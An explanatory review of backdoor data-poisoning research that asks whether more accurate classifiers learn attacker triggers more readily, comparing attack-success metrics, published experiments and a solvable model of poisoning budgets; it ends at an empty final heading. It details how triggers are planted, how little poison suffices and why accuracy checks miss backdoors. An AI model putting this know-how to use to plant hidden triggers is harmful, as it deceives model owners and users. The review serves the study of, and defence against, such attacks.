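# Do more accurate models learn backdoor triggers more readily? Benign accuracy and attack success

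## Backdoor poisoning, and what the claim says

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model returns an output that the attacker chose. In the most studied form, the attacker only alters part of the data that someone else uses to train the model, which makes the attack a kind of data poisoning. Some other kinds of data poisoning aim to ruin a model's overall performance, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks that the owner can usually detect those by monitoring accuracy. A backdoor lowers accuracy so little that the same check rarely catches it.

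A recurring claim in the research is that models that are more accurate on their ordinary task also learn the attacker's rule more readily. If this is true, a buyer who picks the most accurate model also picks the one most exposed to backdoors. But "more accurate" and "more readily" can each mean several things, and the usual score for a backdoor's success itself changes with the model's accuracy, so the claim has to be made more precise before an experiment can test it.

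### How a backdoor gets into a model

*BadNets* (2017), which introduced the attack, includes a simple example using greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model is a small network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly after clean training. The trigger is one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, a spot that is dark in every original image. The attacker copies a random fraction of the training images, brightens the pixel in each copy and changes the label, say from 1 to 5. The victim model, which is the model trained on this mixture, adjusts its parameters as usual to reduce the error over all the images, including the altered copies. In some runs the experimenters had to change the step size or batch size before training converged. Only the pixel distinguishes a 1 labelled 5 from a 1 labelled 1, so the network learns to respond to the pixel.

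After training, the network still classifies a plain 1 as a 1 but classifies a 1 with the pixel lit as a 5. *BadNets* tests all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and in some cases slightly lower. The backdoored network missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a second experiment, a traffic-sign detector classified a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

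### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

The altered digits carry wrong labels, which makes this dirty-label poisoning. Its weakness is that a person inspecting the data can see the mistake. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score how well each of 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, fitted its label. About 20 of the 300 worst-fitting images were poisoned, and many of those were plainly mislabelled.

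In clean-label poisoning, every altered sample has a label that looks right to a human. The obvious method, putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, hardly works. When Tsipras and colleagues tried it, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class, even at 25% poisoning. A network can learn to label a picture of a bird "bird" from the bird alone, so it tends not to rely on the trigger. The attack became effective once they made the pictures harder to recognise. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, according to NIST, but they suit the common case where outsiders can submit data and someone else labels it.

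With dirty labels, an image's content contradicts its label, and only the trigger explains the label. With clean labels, the content also explains the label, so a model that recognizes content well might rely less on the trigger. Higher accuracy might therefore raise attack success with dirty labels and lower it with clean ones, though this is a conjecture based on the mechanism, not a measured result.

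An attacker can also corrupt only the labels and leave the training images unchanged. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced such an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Changing 3% of the labels made the victim model classify 99.7% of triggered images from one class as the attacker's chosen class, and lowered its accuracy by about three points.

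### The metrics

Let $f$ be the victim model, $f_0$ the same model trained on clean data, $T(x)$ the input $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ the true label and $t$ the attacker's target label. If the attacker has altered $m$ of $n$ training samples, then

$$\text{poison rate} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{benign accuracy}(f) = \frac{\#\{f(x)=y\}}{\#\{x\}},$$

$$\text{clean accuracy drop} = \text{benign accuracy}(f_0) - \text{benign accuracy}(f),$$

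$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{y \neq t,\ f(T(x)) = t\}}{\#\{y \neq t\}}.$$

All the counts use test inputs that the model did not see in training. Many papers call benign accuracy "clean accuracy", and ASR stands for attack success rate.

The accuracy drop is usually small. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained more than 11,000 backdoored image classifiers. The largest average drop they report is from 83.96% to 81.90%, for a ResNet (a widely used deep network) on a 200-class dataset at a poison rate of 2%. Nearly every other combination lost less than one percentage point.

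ASR is defined less consistently. The condition $y \neq t$ restricts it to inputs outside the target class, and Tsipras and colleagues and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) define it that way. But Abad and colleagues count every triggered input, as does *CatBack* (2025), a paper on attacks against tabular data. Under that looser definition, a trigger with no effect scores about 10% on ten balanced classes, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report a similar pattern in *TROJANZOO*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. One attack failed on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when its trigger was too faint, but it still scored 10.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

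Leaving out the target class does not finish the job, since a model also sends some other inputs to the target class by ordinary mistake. Dey and Islam measured this floor in models trained on clean labels. Such a model put 6.1% of triggered dogs among the cats and only 0.1% of triggered trucks among the deer. To strip these mistakes out, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, report a flip rate beside the conventional ASR:

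$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#\{y \neq t,\ f(x) \neq t,\ f(T(x)) = t\}}{\#\{y \neq t\}}.$$

The attack now counts as successful on an input only if the input's true class is not the target class and the model classifies it as the target class with the trigger but not without it.

The choice of score can reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and vulnerability. Jin and colleagues tested an older attack on tissue images labelled tumour or no tumour, with no tumour as the target class. With a ResNet-50 backbone, benign accuracy was 83.34% and conventional ASR was 57.02%. With DINOv2, a newer pretrained backbone, accuracy was 98.50% and ASR was 33.87%. By conventional ASR, the less accurate model looks far more vulnerable. But the flip rates were 1.89% for ResNet-50 and 2.49% for DINOv2, with overlapping confidence intervals. The attack failed on both models, and nearly all of the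 57.02% came from images that had no tumour or that the model already misclassified as having none.

A calculation with two hypothetical models shows where each score is misleading. Both models are tested on ten balanced classes and spread their errors evenly. Model A is 95% accurate and model B is 60% accurate.

| Score | A, trigger has no effect | B, trigger has no effect | A, trigger always works | B, trigger always works |
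|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR over all triggered inputs | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR without the target class | 0.6% | 4.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 0% | 99.4% | 95.6% |

Under the standard definition, model B looks about eight times as vulnerable as A to a trigger that does nothing. The flip rate fixes this but introduces a smaller bias in the opposite direction. Inputs that the model already assigns to the target class cannot flip but still count in the denominator, so an inaccurate model's maximum flip rate is a few points lower. This biases the comparison toward the claim that accurate models are more vulnerable. Dividing only by the inputs that could flip would remove the bias. Another remedy is to report the floor next to the ASR. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) does this by reporting the share of triggered images that a clean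 model assigns to the target class.

### What "more accurate" and "more readily" can mean

One model can be more accurate than another because its architecture suits the data better. On CIFAR-10, the clean ResNet-18 of Pang and colleagues reached 95.37%, while their VGG-13, an older and plainer design, reached 92.44%. A model can also be more accurate because it has more parameters than another of the same design, or because it was trained longer or better. Two snapshots from a single training run can therefore differ in accuracy despite having the same architecture and size. Accuracy can also be higher because the task is easier. The same ResNet-18 scored 98.18% on traffic signs and 73.97% on CIFAR-100.

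Each of these comparisons changes something besides accuracy. Architectures differ in depth and size as well as quality, and larger models have more capacity, meaning they can fit a richer set of rules. Changing the task often changes the number of classes, which affects the ASR. The simplest attack in the TrojanZoo benchmark had an ASR of 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on CIFAR-100. TrojanZoo attributes the gap to the difficulty of forcing inputs from so many classes into one. If its ASR counts images that already belong to the target class, as the 10.3% and 1.0% above suggest, roughly a third of the gap arises only because those images make up a larger share of CIFAR-10.

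"More readily" is also ambiguous. It can mean a higher ASR at a fixed poison rate, or fewer poisoned samples for the same ASR (a budget curve shows this trade-off for triggers of different strength). It can also mean that the trigger works after fewer training steps, or that more of the ASR remains after the owner fine-tunes the model or tries to clean it.

These measures can give different results in practice. In the experiments of Abad and colleagues, VGG had a higher ASR than ResNet and GoogLeNet at a poison rate of 0.5%, but the other two caught up as the rate rose. A study run only at the higher rates would have found little difference between the three. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) describes nine attacks in which the training loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and faster still for the stronger attacks. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports that this is usually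 the case, but in some runs of the BadNets attack the loss fell more slowly on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and the ASR still ended up high. Both papers compare poisoned and clean samples within one model, so neither shows whether an accurate model learns the trigger faster than an inaccurate one.

Studies often test one reading of the claim and are then used as evidence for another, sometimes in their own conclusions. Abad and colleagues compared four architectures, one of them with different layers left trainable, and concluded that models with larger capacity are more vulnerable. Their ResNet was more accurate than their VGG on CIFAR-10 (96.88% against 93.02%), so the same data are evidence against a simple link with accuracy. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) attributes the high ASR of vision transformers to their architecture, capacity, tendency to memorise and the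 failure of later cleaning, without an experiment to separate the four.

Jin and colleagues are more careful, but their result is easy to misquote. They saved snapshots of one ResNet-50 at different levels of benign accuracy and found that the more accurate snapshots had a higher ASR after later fine-tuning on clean data (correlation 0.541). This result is about how well a better-trained model retains a backdoor, so it isn't evidence that a better architecture learns a trigger from fewer samples. The same model's ASR had passed 90% while its benign accuracy was still near 20%, and for a rival attack the correlation with accuracy was −0.457.

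### Memorising samples and learning a rule

Papers on backdoors often say that the victim model has "memorised" the trigger, which can mean either that it stored individual training samples or that it learned a general relation. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) studies models made to store individual training images, where the number of parameters limits how many images a model can hold. An ordinary backdoor requires much less storage, but the model has to learn a single general relation, that the trigger predicts the target label, which must hold for inputs it has never seen.

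ASR on unseen test inputs distinguishes a model that has learned a rule from one that has only stored its poisoned samples. The second kind would fit the training set perfectly but have a very low ASR on new triggered images. The digit classifiers of *BadNets* clearly did more than store samples, and some of their first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) makes the same distinction, although it uses the word "memorisation" for both. It separates memorising whole samples from memorising an element that recurs across them, classes backdoors as the second, and judges them by the loss on test samples outside the training data. Most evaluations reuse the exact trigger from training, as *Lilith* (2026) observes, so they show that the rule carries over to new inputs but not whether it carries over to new triggers.

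Backdoors are learned rules, so a model's skill at finding predictive patterns could help explain how readily it learns them. Model size could also play a part, and would be the natural explanation if backdoors worked by storage.

### Three views

Researchers hold three main views on the question. The feature-extraction view is that whatever makes a model good at learning useful patterns also helps it learn the trigger, as Pang and colleagues suggested when they compared architectures. The capacity view is that a model needs spare capacity to learn a backdoor as an extra rule on top of the ordinary task, and that accuracy matters only to the extent that it comes with that spare capacity. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) gives the theoretical version of this view, tying the vulnerability of a learning problem to a quantity it calls memorization capacity. The third view is that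 there is no fixed link, and that the attack, the data and the training procedure determine whether the more accurate model is more vulnerable.

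## The view that better feature extraction makes triggers easier to learn

Networks that extract features better may also learn triggers more easily, because a trigger is one more pattern that predicts a label during training. In the first version of TrojanZoo, from December 2020, Pang and colleagues wrote that architectures with better feature extraction "may also allow more effective propagation of trigger patterns". The 2022 revision keeps this explanation in the body text but no longer lists it among its numbered remarks.

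### Three architectures on CIFAR-10

In these experiments, the attacker trains the model, and the victim adds a small classifier to its already backdoored feature extractor. Pang and colleagues ran eight attacks on three architectures. For each combination, they made ten backdoored models and tested each one on 100 images, with and without the trigger. Of the three architectures, those with higher benign accuracy were also more vulnerable.

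| Architecture | How the layers connect | Benign accuracy | Vulnerability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Each block adds its input to its output | 95.37% | 1 |
| DenseNet-121 | Each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block | 93.84% | 2 |
| VGG-13 | Each layer receives only the previous layer's output | 92.44% | 3 |

To explain this, Pang and colleagues suggest that the residual, or skip, connections that help a network extract features also carry trigger patterns forward. ResNet and DenseNet use these connections to pass earlier signals directly to later layers. VGG lacks them, so a faint response to a small trigger has to persist through every layer.

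Three of the eight attacks seemed insensitive to the architecture. In Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, the attacker adds a separate module that recognises the trigger and overwrites the prediction, so the original network doesn't need to learn the trigger. Latent Backdoor works on the model's internal representation of triggered inputs, and Input-Model Co-optimization tunes the trigger and the model together. These last two reached an ASR of 100% in the main CIFAR-10 experiments even with a faint trigger, so a better architecture could not have raised it. The three exceptions are therefore weak evidence against the view, and they suggest that architecture matters less when an attack relies more on the attacker's own optimisation.

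The ranking is weak evidence of a general link between accuracy and attack success. Three architectures can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated rankings would match one time in six. The benign accuracies span less than three percentage points, and the networks also differ in depth and size. The explanation doesn't account for the whole ranking either, since DenseNet has more direct connections than ResNet but came second. Abad and colleagues found VGG more vulnerable than ResNet at a poison rate of 0.5%.

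Pang and colleagues also halved the gradient (the signal used to update each layer) flowing back through the skip connections during training. ASR rose slightly, mainly for small triggers. This did not change the forward pass, so the experiment does not test whether skip connections carry a trigger forward. They also tried it only with Input-Model Co-optimization, one of the attacks that architecture hardly affected.

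*Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018) compares a feature extractor with two compressed versions of the same basic design, made by removing its less important filters and retraining. In one setting, system accuracy was 13.3% higher and ASR 28% higher with no compression than with the strongest compression. This fits the feature-extraction view, but removing filters also reduces capacity, so the capacity view explains the result equally well. The trigger was also a single specific input, so the model could store it without learning a general rule.

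Another early result is evidence against feature quality as the explanation. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) reports three networks with similar benign accuracy but ASRs of 50.27% (VGG-16), 37.55% (ResNet-50) and 30.25% (MobileNet). It attributes the difference to spare parameters in the larger network.

### Moving a backdoor between datasets

TrojanZoo also tests attacks in which the attacker has no access to the victim's data. The attacker plants the backdoor using a different dataset, and the attack succeeds only if the backdoor still works after the victim adapts the model. Pang and colleagues tried this in both directions between CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The figures below are for their version of BadNets, the simplest attack they tested.

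| Backdoor planted on | Victim's task | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 90.0% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 8.4% |

The backdoor from ImageNet mostly survived the transfer, but the one from CIFAR-10 disappeared, since its 8.4% success rate is no better than the roughly 10% that an ineffective trigger can score on ten classes. Pang and colleagues reason that a model pretrained on complex images extracts features that remain useful on simpler ones, and that "as a side effect" it may also keep propagating the trigger. A model pretrained on simple images has features that generalise poorly, and its response to the trigger fails too.

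If this reading is right, benign accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. The explanation depends on features that are useful across many tasks, and a model's high accuracy on its own test set is weak evidence that it has them. The clean ResNet-18 scored 92.40% on the ImageNet subset and 95.37% on CIFAR-10, so the backdoor that transferred came from the setting with the lower score.

The result also rests mainly on one attack. Of the four others that Pang and colleagues moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, one had a success rate of 26.9% and the rest scored between 10.0% and 14.3%, close to chance. Pang and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks fit the trigger and the model too closely to the original data. If so, good general features are not enough to preserve a backdoor.

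Image size could instead explain the asymmetry. The trigger was three pixels square in both datasets. At the image sizes TrojanZoo lists, it covers nearly 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 0.02% of an ImageNet image. ResNet averages its responses over the whole image before classifying, so the same nine pixels count for much more in the smaller image. That alone could make the move to CIFAR-10 easier than the move away from it.

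### The trigger as a strong feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, that a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Many defences instead treat poisoned samples as outliers. To illustrate their argument, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Some triggers arise without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball".

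They then define how strong a feature is. Let $\phi$ be a feature that an input either has or lacks, and let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on inputs with that feature when exactly $k$ training samples contain it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the label given in the training data, and the average leaves out inputs on which the model trained. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more sample:

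$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

A picture of a rare dog breed has high strength because a few examples quickly improve accuracy on that breed, while a patch of sky has low strength. For a successful backdoor, $g_\phi$ must start low, since the trigger has no effect on a clean model, and end high, since the trigger controls the poisoned model's output. Somewhere in between, it has to rise steeply. Khaddaj and colleagues also assume that, halfway through this rise, the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of samples.

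To test this assumption, they trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, using random subsets of the data, and estimated how much each sample contributed. If the assumption holds, the estimates should pick out the poisoned samples. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the estimates scored at least 97 in seven of the eight settings. The exception was a dirty-label attack with 5% poisoning, which scored 60.9. Adding poisoned samples in that setting no longer changed the output, presumably because half of them were already enough. With smaller subsets, the score rose to 99.3.

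These results support the idea that models treat triggers as strong features. They do not show that better models learn triggers more easily, because every network in the study was a ResNet-9 with a benign accuracy of about 86% or 87%. That claim needs the further argument that the curve $g_\phi(k)$ depends on the learner as well as on the data, so a learner that needs fewer pictures to recognise a rare breed might also need fewer poisoned samples to learn a trigger.

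That step is plausible, but the argument also implies that if a trigger is stronger than anything else in the data, accurate and inaccurate models will both learn it and end up near 100% ASR. A better learner should have an advantage only when the trigger is faint or the poisoned samples are few. With clean labels, the model can also learn the label from the image content instead of the trigger. At 1.5% poisoning, the networks of Khaddaj and colleagues still classified 75.58% of triggered images correctly after a clean-label attack, compared with 19.90% and 49.57% after two dirty-label attacks. The strong-feature argument does not determine whether a better learner would gain more from the content or from the trigger.

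### Newer backbones in vision and speech

Vision transformers are often cited in this debate. They divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, whereas a convolutional network such as ResNet builds its representation from small neighbourhoods. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* compares a vision transformer with four convolutional networks and reports the highest attack success rate for the transformer. The paper's explanation is a conjecture that cites the transformer's capacity as much as its good features.

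The experiment is also a poor test of how readily a model first learns a trigger. The clean-label attack is designed to stay weak until the owner has the model unlearn certain samples. In the baseline runs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ASR was 28.3% before unlearning and as high as 92.7% after it. The explanation for the transformer's result concerns the stage after unlearning, when the attack is stronger. The learning rate also differed, at 0.01 for the transformer and the ResNet-50 and 0.1 in the baseline. The paper does not relate the ranking to the five models' benign accuracy.

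Speech models provide more closely matched comparisons. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained speech encoders to recognise emotions, using the same training settings and poison rates for each. The encoders had learned their features from large amounts of speech, mostly without human labels (self-supervised learning). They argue that such rich representations allow "rapid memorization of small but consistent acoustic patterns", and conclude that self-supervised models are particularly susceptible to backdoor attacks.

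But all four encoders are self-supervised, so the comparison lacks a model with poorer features. The lowest poison rate was 10%, far above the rates in most of the image experiments. The authors report high ASR even at low poison rates, which leaves little room for ASR to differ between encoders. Their ASR also counts utterances that already belong to the target emotion. On a dataset with three equally common emotions, a trigger with no effect would therefore have an ASR of about a third.

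*GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using speaker identification with 251 speakers, where the floor is well under 1%. Its trigger is a filter that slightly delays some frequencies of the recording. The paper tests three backbones, the older x-vector and the newer ECAPA-TDNN and RawNet3, on two datasets at a poison rate of 5%. ASR was above 94% in all six combinations, with a mean of 97.00%. Benign accuracy varied far more. For ECAPA-TDNN, it was about 98% on LibriSpeech, a dataset of clearly read speech, and at least 20 points lower on VoxCeleb1, which comes from interviews and other media recordings.

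So a 20-point drop in accuracy hardly affected the attack. This is evidence against a simple link between accuracy and ASR, though it compares one architecture on two tasks rather than two architectures on one task. It also fits the limit that the strong-feature argument implies, where a trigger is so easy to learn that it works on every model. Xiong and colleagues found that the success of earlier attacks, which impose a fixed pattern on the timing of the sound waves, varied substantially with dataset and architecture. In TrojanZoo, architecture similarly mattered for some attacks but hardly at all for the strongest.

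### What would set this view apart

The feature-extraction view predicts that if two networks have the same number of parameters and are trained on the same data with the same poisoned samples, the one that learns better features should be easier to backdoor. It should need fewer poisoned samples or a fainter trigger to reach a given ASR. On the capacity view, the two should be about equally vulnerable, as long as parameter count is a fair measure of capacity. If there is no fixed link, which network is easier to backdoor should vary with the attack or dataset.

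The comparisons so far do not settle whether better feature extraction makes triggers easier to learn. The three TrojanZoo architectures differ in size, and compressing an extractor changes its size by design. The four speech encoders come closest to a fair comparison, since each has roughly 95 million parameters. That experiment would be a direct test if it poisoned well under 10% of the training data and added an encoder of the same size with weaker features. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) isolates the effect of learning features in theory, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

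## How feature learning lowers the cost of an attack in a solvable model

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* compares two versions of one small classifier on the same poisoned data. Only one version can adapt an internal feature to the data. Exact formulas give benign accuracy and ASR, so the comparison avoids most of the differences in size, depth and training that complicate experiments on real architectures. When poisoned samples are scarce, a much weaker trigger is enough to backdoor the version that learns a feature, although both versions are equally accurate on clean inputs.

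### The poisoned data and the two models

The clean data consist of two equally common classes, positive and negative. Each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread around its mean. The two means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far the points spread in each direction. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the positive class, moves each of these points by $\alpha v$ and changes its label to negative. Here $v$ is a unit vector, and the trigger strength $\alpha$ is the distance moved. Because the positive class is half of the data, $\pi = 0.01$ corresponds to a poison rate of 0.5%.

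Two numbers summarise the geometry:

$$S = \sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu}, \qquad T = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

$S$ measures how well separated the classes are, as the distance from each class mean to the midpoint in units of the noise. The best possible benign accuracy is $\Phi(S)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $S$. For $S = 1.5$, that is 93.3%. $T$ converts trigger strength into the same units, so the trigger moves an input by $\alpha T$ standard deviations of noise. The results below are for a trigger that, in these units, is at right angles to the line between the class means. A trigger that pointed towards the negative class would make even a clean model misclassify inputs.

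The classifier, called a quadratic neuron, gives each input $x$ the score

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c.$$

The model predicts the positive class when $f(x) > 0$. The first term of $f$ is a linear score. The second is the square of the input's position along a direction $u$, the model's only internal feature, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. Training minimises the mean squared error between $f(x)$ and the label ($+1$ or $-1$) over the whole data distribution, as if the sample were infinite.

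The linear regime sets $\beta$ to zero to represent lazy training, in which a network's internal representation stays almost fixed and training fits only a linear read-out. In the feature-learning regime, $u$ adapts to the poisoned data and training fits $\beta$ too. To keep the mathematics exact, the paper sets $u$ by hand to the direction most sensitive to the trigger, $u^* = \Sigma^{-1}v/T$.

### Why a linear model needs a strong trigger

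The poisoned points can affect a linear model only through their average position. These points lie a distance $\alpha$ along $v$ and have negative labels, so least squares tilts $w$ slightly against $v$, in proportion to $\pi\alpha$. The trigger moves a test input the same distance $\alpha$ along $v$, which lowers its score in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$.

For a small poison fraction and a strong trigger, the exact formula approaches

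$$\text{ASR}_{\text{linear}} = \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{e}{e+2}\right), \qquad e = \pi\alpha^2T^2.$$

The attacker's choices affect ASR only through $e$. The budget curve gives the weakest trigger strength $\alpha$ that reaches a chosen ASR at each poison fraction $\pi$, and it follows $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$. With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong to reach the same ASR.

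### How the feature becomes a trigger detector

Along the direction $u^*$, clean points cluster within a few standard deviations of zero, while poisoned points cluster around $\alpha T$. Squaring widens that gap, so the squared feature separates the poisoned points well. Training gives it the weight

$$\beta \approx -\pi\,\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,(\alpha T)^2.$$

Without poison, $\beta$ is zero, because the clean task has no use for a quadratic term. As the trigger gets stronger, the weight grows as $\alpha^2$, and so does the squared feature on a triggered input. Their product lowers the score by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$, where the linear model had $\pi\alpha^2$. The limiting formula has the same form as before with a different quantity inside:

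$$\text{ASR}_{\text{feature}} = \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{q}{q+4}\right), \qquad q = \pi\alpha^4T^4.$$

The budget curve is now $\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$, so with a hundredth of the poison, the trigger has to be only about 3.2 times as strong.

As the trigger gets stronger, both formulas level off at $\Phi((1+S^2)/S)$, which is 98.5% for $S = 1.5$. Feature learning reduces the budget needed to reach a given ASR but does not raise the maximum, so the two models become equally vulnerable when the budget is large enough.

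Benign accuracy stays at $\Phi(S)$ in both regimes, apart from terms of order $\pi^2$. The poison makes the model slightly less accurate on the positive class and more accurate on the negative class by the same amount, so the changes cancel in the average. For $S = 1.5$ and $\pi = 0.01$, each change is about 0.28 percentage points to first order, so even measuring accuracy separately for each class would show little difference.

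### What the two budget curves cost an attacker

Suppose that $S = 1.5$ and $T = 1$, and that the attacker wants an ASR of 90%. The limiting formulas give these trigger strengths:

| Poison fraction $\pi$ | Linear model | Feature learner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 18.8 | 13.3 |

The advantage of attacking the feature learner grows as the poison becomes rarer. At $\pi = 0.01$, however, the limiting formula overstates this advantage. Solving the paper's exact formulas numerically gives about 7.7 for the feature learner, which reduces the ratio to about 3.3. At $\pi = 0.0001$ the exact figure is about 19.4, so the limiting formula is much closer.

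None of these triggers is small compared with the distance between the classes. The class means are 3 units apart, so a trigger of strength 6 moves an input twice that far. The trigger does not show up in benign accuracy because it moves the input in a direction that carries no information about the class.

If the number of poisoned samples stays constant while the dataset grows, $\pi$ shrinks, and a trigger of fixed strength eventually stops working. To compensate, the trigger's strength has to grow as the fourth root of the dataset's size, which is slower than the square root for a linear model. The paper offers its result as a mechanism for the finding in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), but the formula implies something weaker, because the required strength still grows with the dataset.

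### Tests on synthetic data and images

The paper tests the theory on synthetic data and on three pairs of image classes: handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each image pair, it estimates the class means and the covariance, draws 10,000 training points from a Gaussian mixture with those values, and measures ASR on 5,000 new points. These results all have $\pi = 0.01$:

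| Data | Trigger strength | Benign accuracy, feature learner | ASR, feature learner | Benign accuracy, linear | ASR, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| MNIST | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The synthetic result is the clearest. The two models are equally accurate, but the feature learner's ASR is more than twice as high. If $T = 1$, as in the paper's illustration of the theory, the exact formulas predict an ASR of about 0.68 for the feature learner, which is close to the measured value, and 0.14 for the linear model. Under this assumption, the trained linear model was easier to attack than predicted, so the measured gap is narrower than the predicted one.

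On the image data, the linear models' ASRs are close to the rates that ordinary errors would produce without a trigger. With two classes and evenly spread errors, those rates are 15% on MNIST, 6% on Fashion-MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10. A trigger of strength 1 therefore had essentially no effect on the linear models, but it almost completely determined the feature learners' predictions on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

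On MNIST, the feature learner's benign accuracy is 12 points higher and its ASR is 82 points higher, which also appears to support the claim that more accurate models are more vulnerable. But the theory predicts equal accuracy in the two regimes, and Gaussian training points should satisfy its assumptions, so something besides the trigger detector must differ between the two MNIST models. The synthetic data are better evidence about the cause, and there the feature learner had a higher ASR without being more accurate. A study that only correlated accuracy with ASR would miss the effect of feature learning on the synthetic data, and on MNIST it might attribute that effect to accuracy.

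The slopes of the measured budget curves were close to $-1/4$ for the feature learner and $-1/2$ for the linear model on all four datasets. These curves cover poison fractions from 1% to 36%, so they don't test the much smaller fractions at which the predicted advantage is largest. In the paper's tests of a neural network trained in both regimes, the feature-learning version needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction on all four datasets, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to one quadratic neuron.

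### Better-separated classes can help or hinder the attack

So far $S$ has been fixed. The limiting formula also shows what happens to ASR when the classes are further apart and clean accuracy is therefore higher, although the paper does not work this out. Let $r = q/(4+q)$. The formula then simplifies to

$$\text{ASR} = \Phi\!\left(S(2r-1) + \frac{r}{S}\right).$$

The number $r$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures the attacker's budget. With $T = 1$ and $\pi = 0.01$, a trigger of strength 6.3 gives $r = 0.8$ and one of strength 3.6 gives $r = 0.3$. Keeping the trigger and the poison fraction fixed while the classes move apart gives these values:

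| $S$ | Benign accuracy | ASR at $r = 0.8$ | ASR at $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 92% | 34% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 95% | 26% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98% | 14% |

With the larger budget, ASR rises with benign accuracy. With the smaller one, it falls.

A clean positive input scores a little below $+1$ on average, and the trigger moves that average a fraction $r$ of the way to $-1$. If $r$ is large, the average falls well below zero, and the attack fails only on inputs that noise pushes back above zero. Better-separated classes make the scores less noisy, so fewer attacks fail and ASR rises. If $r$ is small, the average stays above zero, and the attack succeeds only on inputs that noise pushes below zero, so less noise lowers ASR.

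For any $r$ up to one half, ASR falls as $S$ grows. At $r = 0.8$, it rises once $S$ exceeds about 1.15. Part of the fall at $r = 0.3$ comes from a decline in the rate of ordinary mistakes, but ASR minus that rate also falls, from about 28 percentage points at $S = 1.5$ to 13 at $S = 3$. The linear model follows the same pattern if $r$ stands for $e/(e+2)$, so the reversal doesn't depend on feature learning.

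The table compares easy and hard tasks, not good and bad models, because $S$ is a property of the data and is the same for every model trained on it. If $x$ were the output of a pretrained feature extractor, a better extractor would give a larger $S$. But the trigger also passes through the extractor, so $T$ would change too, whereas the table keeps $T$ fixed. An extractor that separates the classes better while suppressing the trigger could make the attack harder even with a large budget.

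### Statistical bounds for any learner

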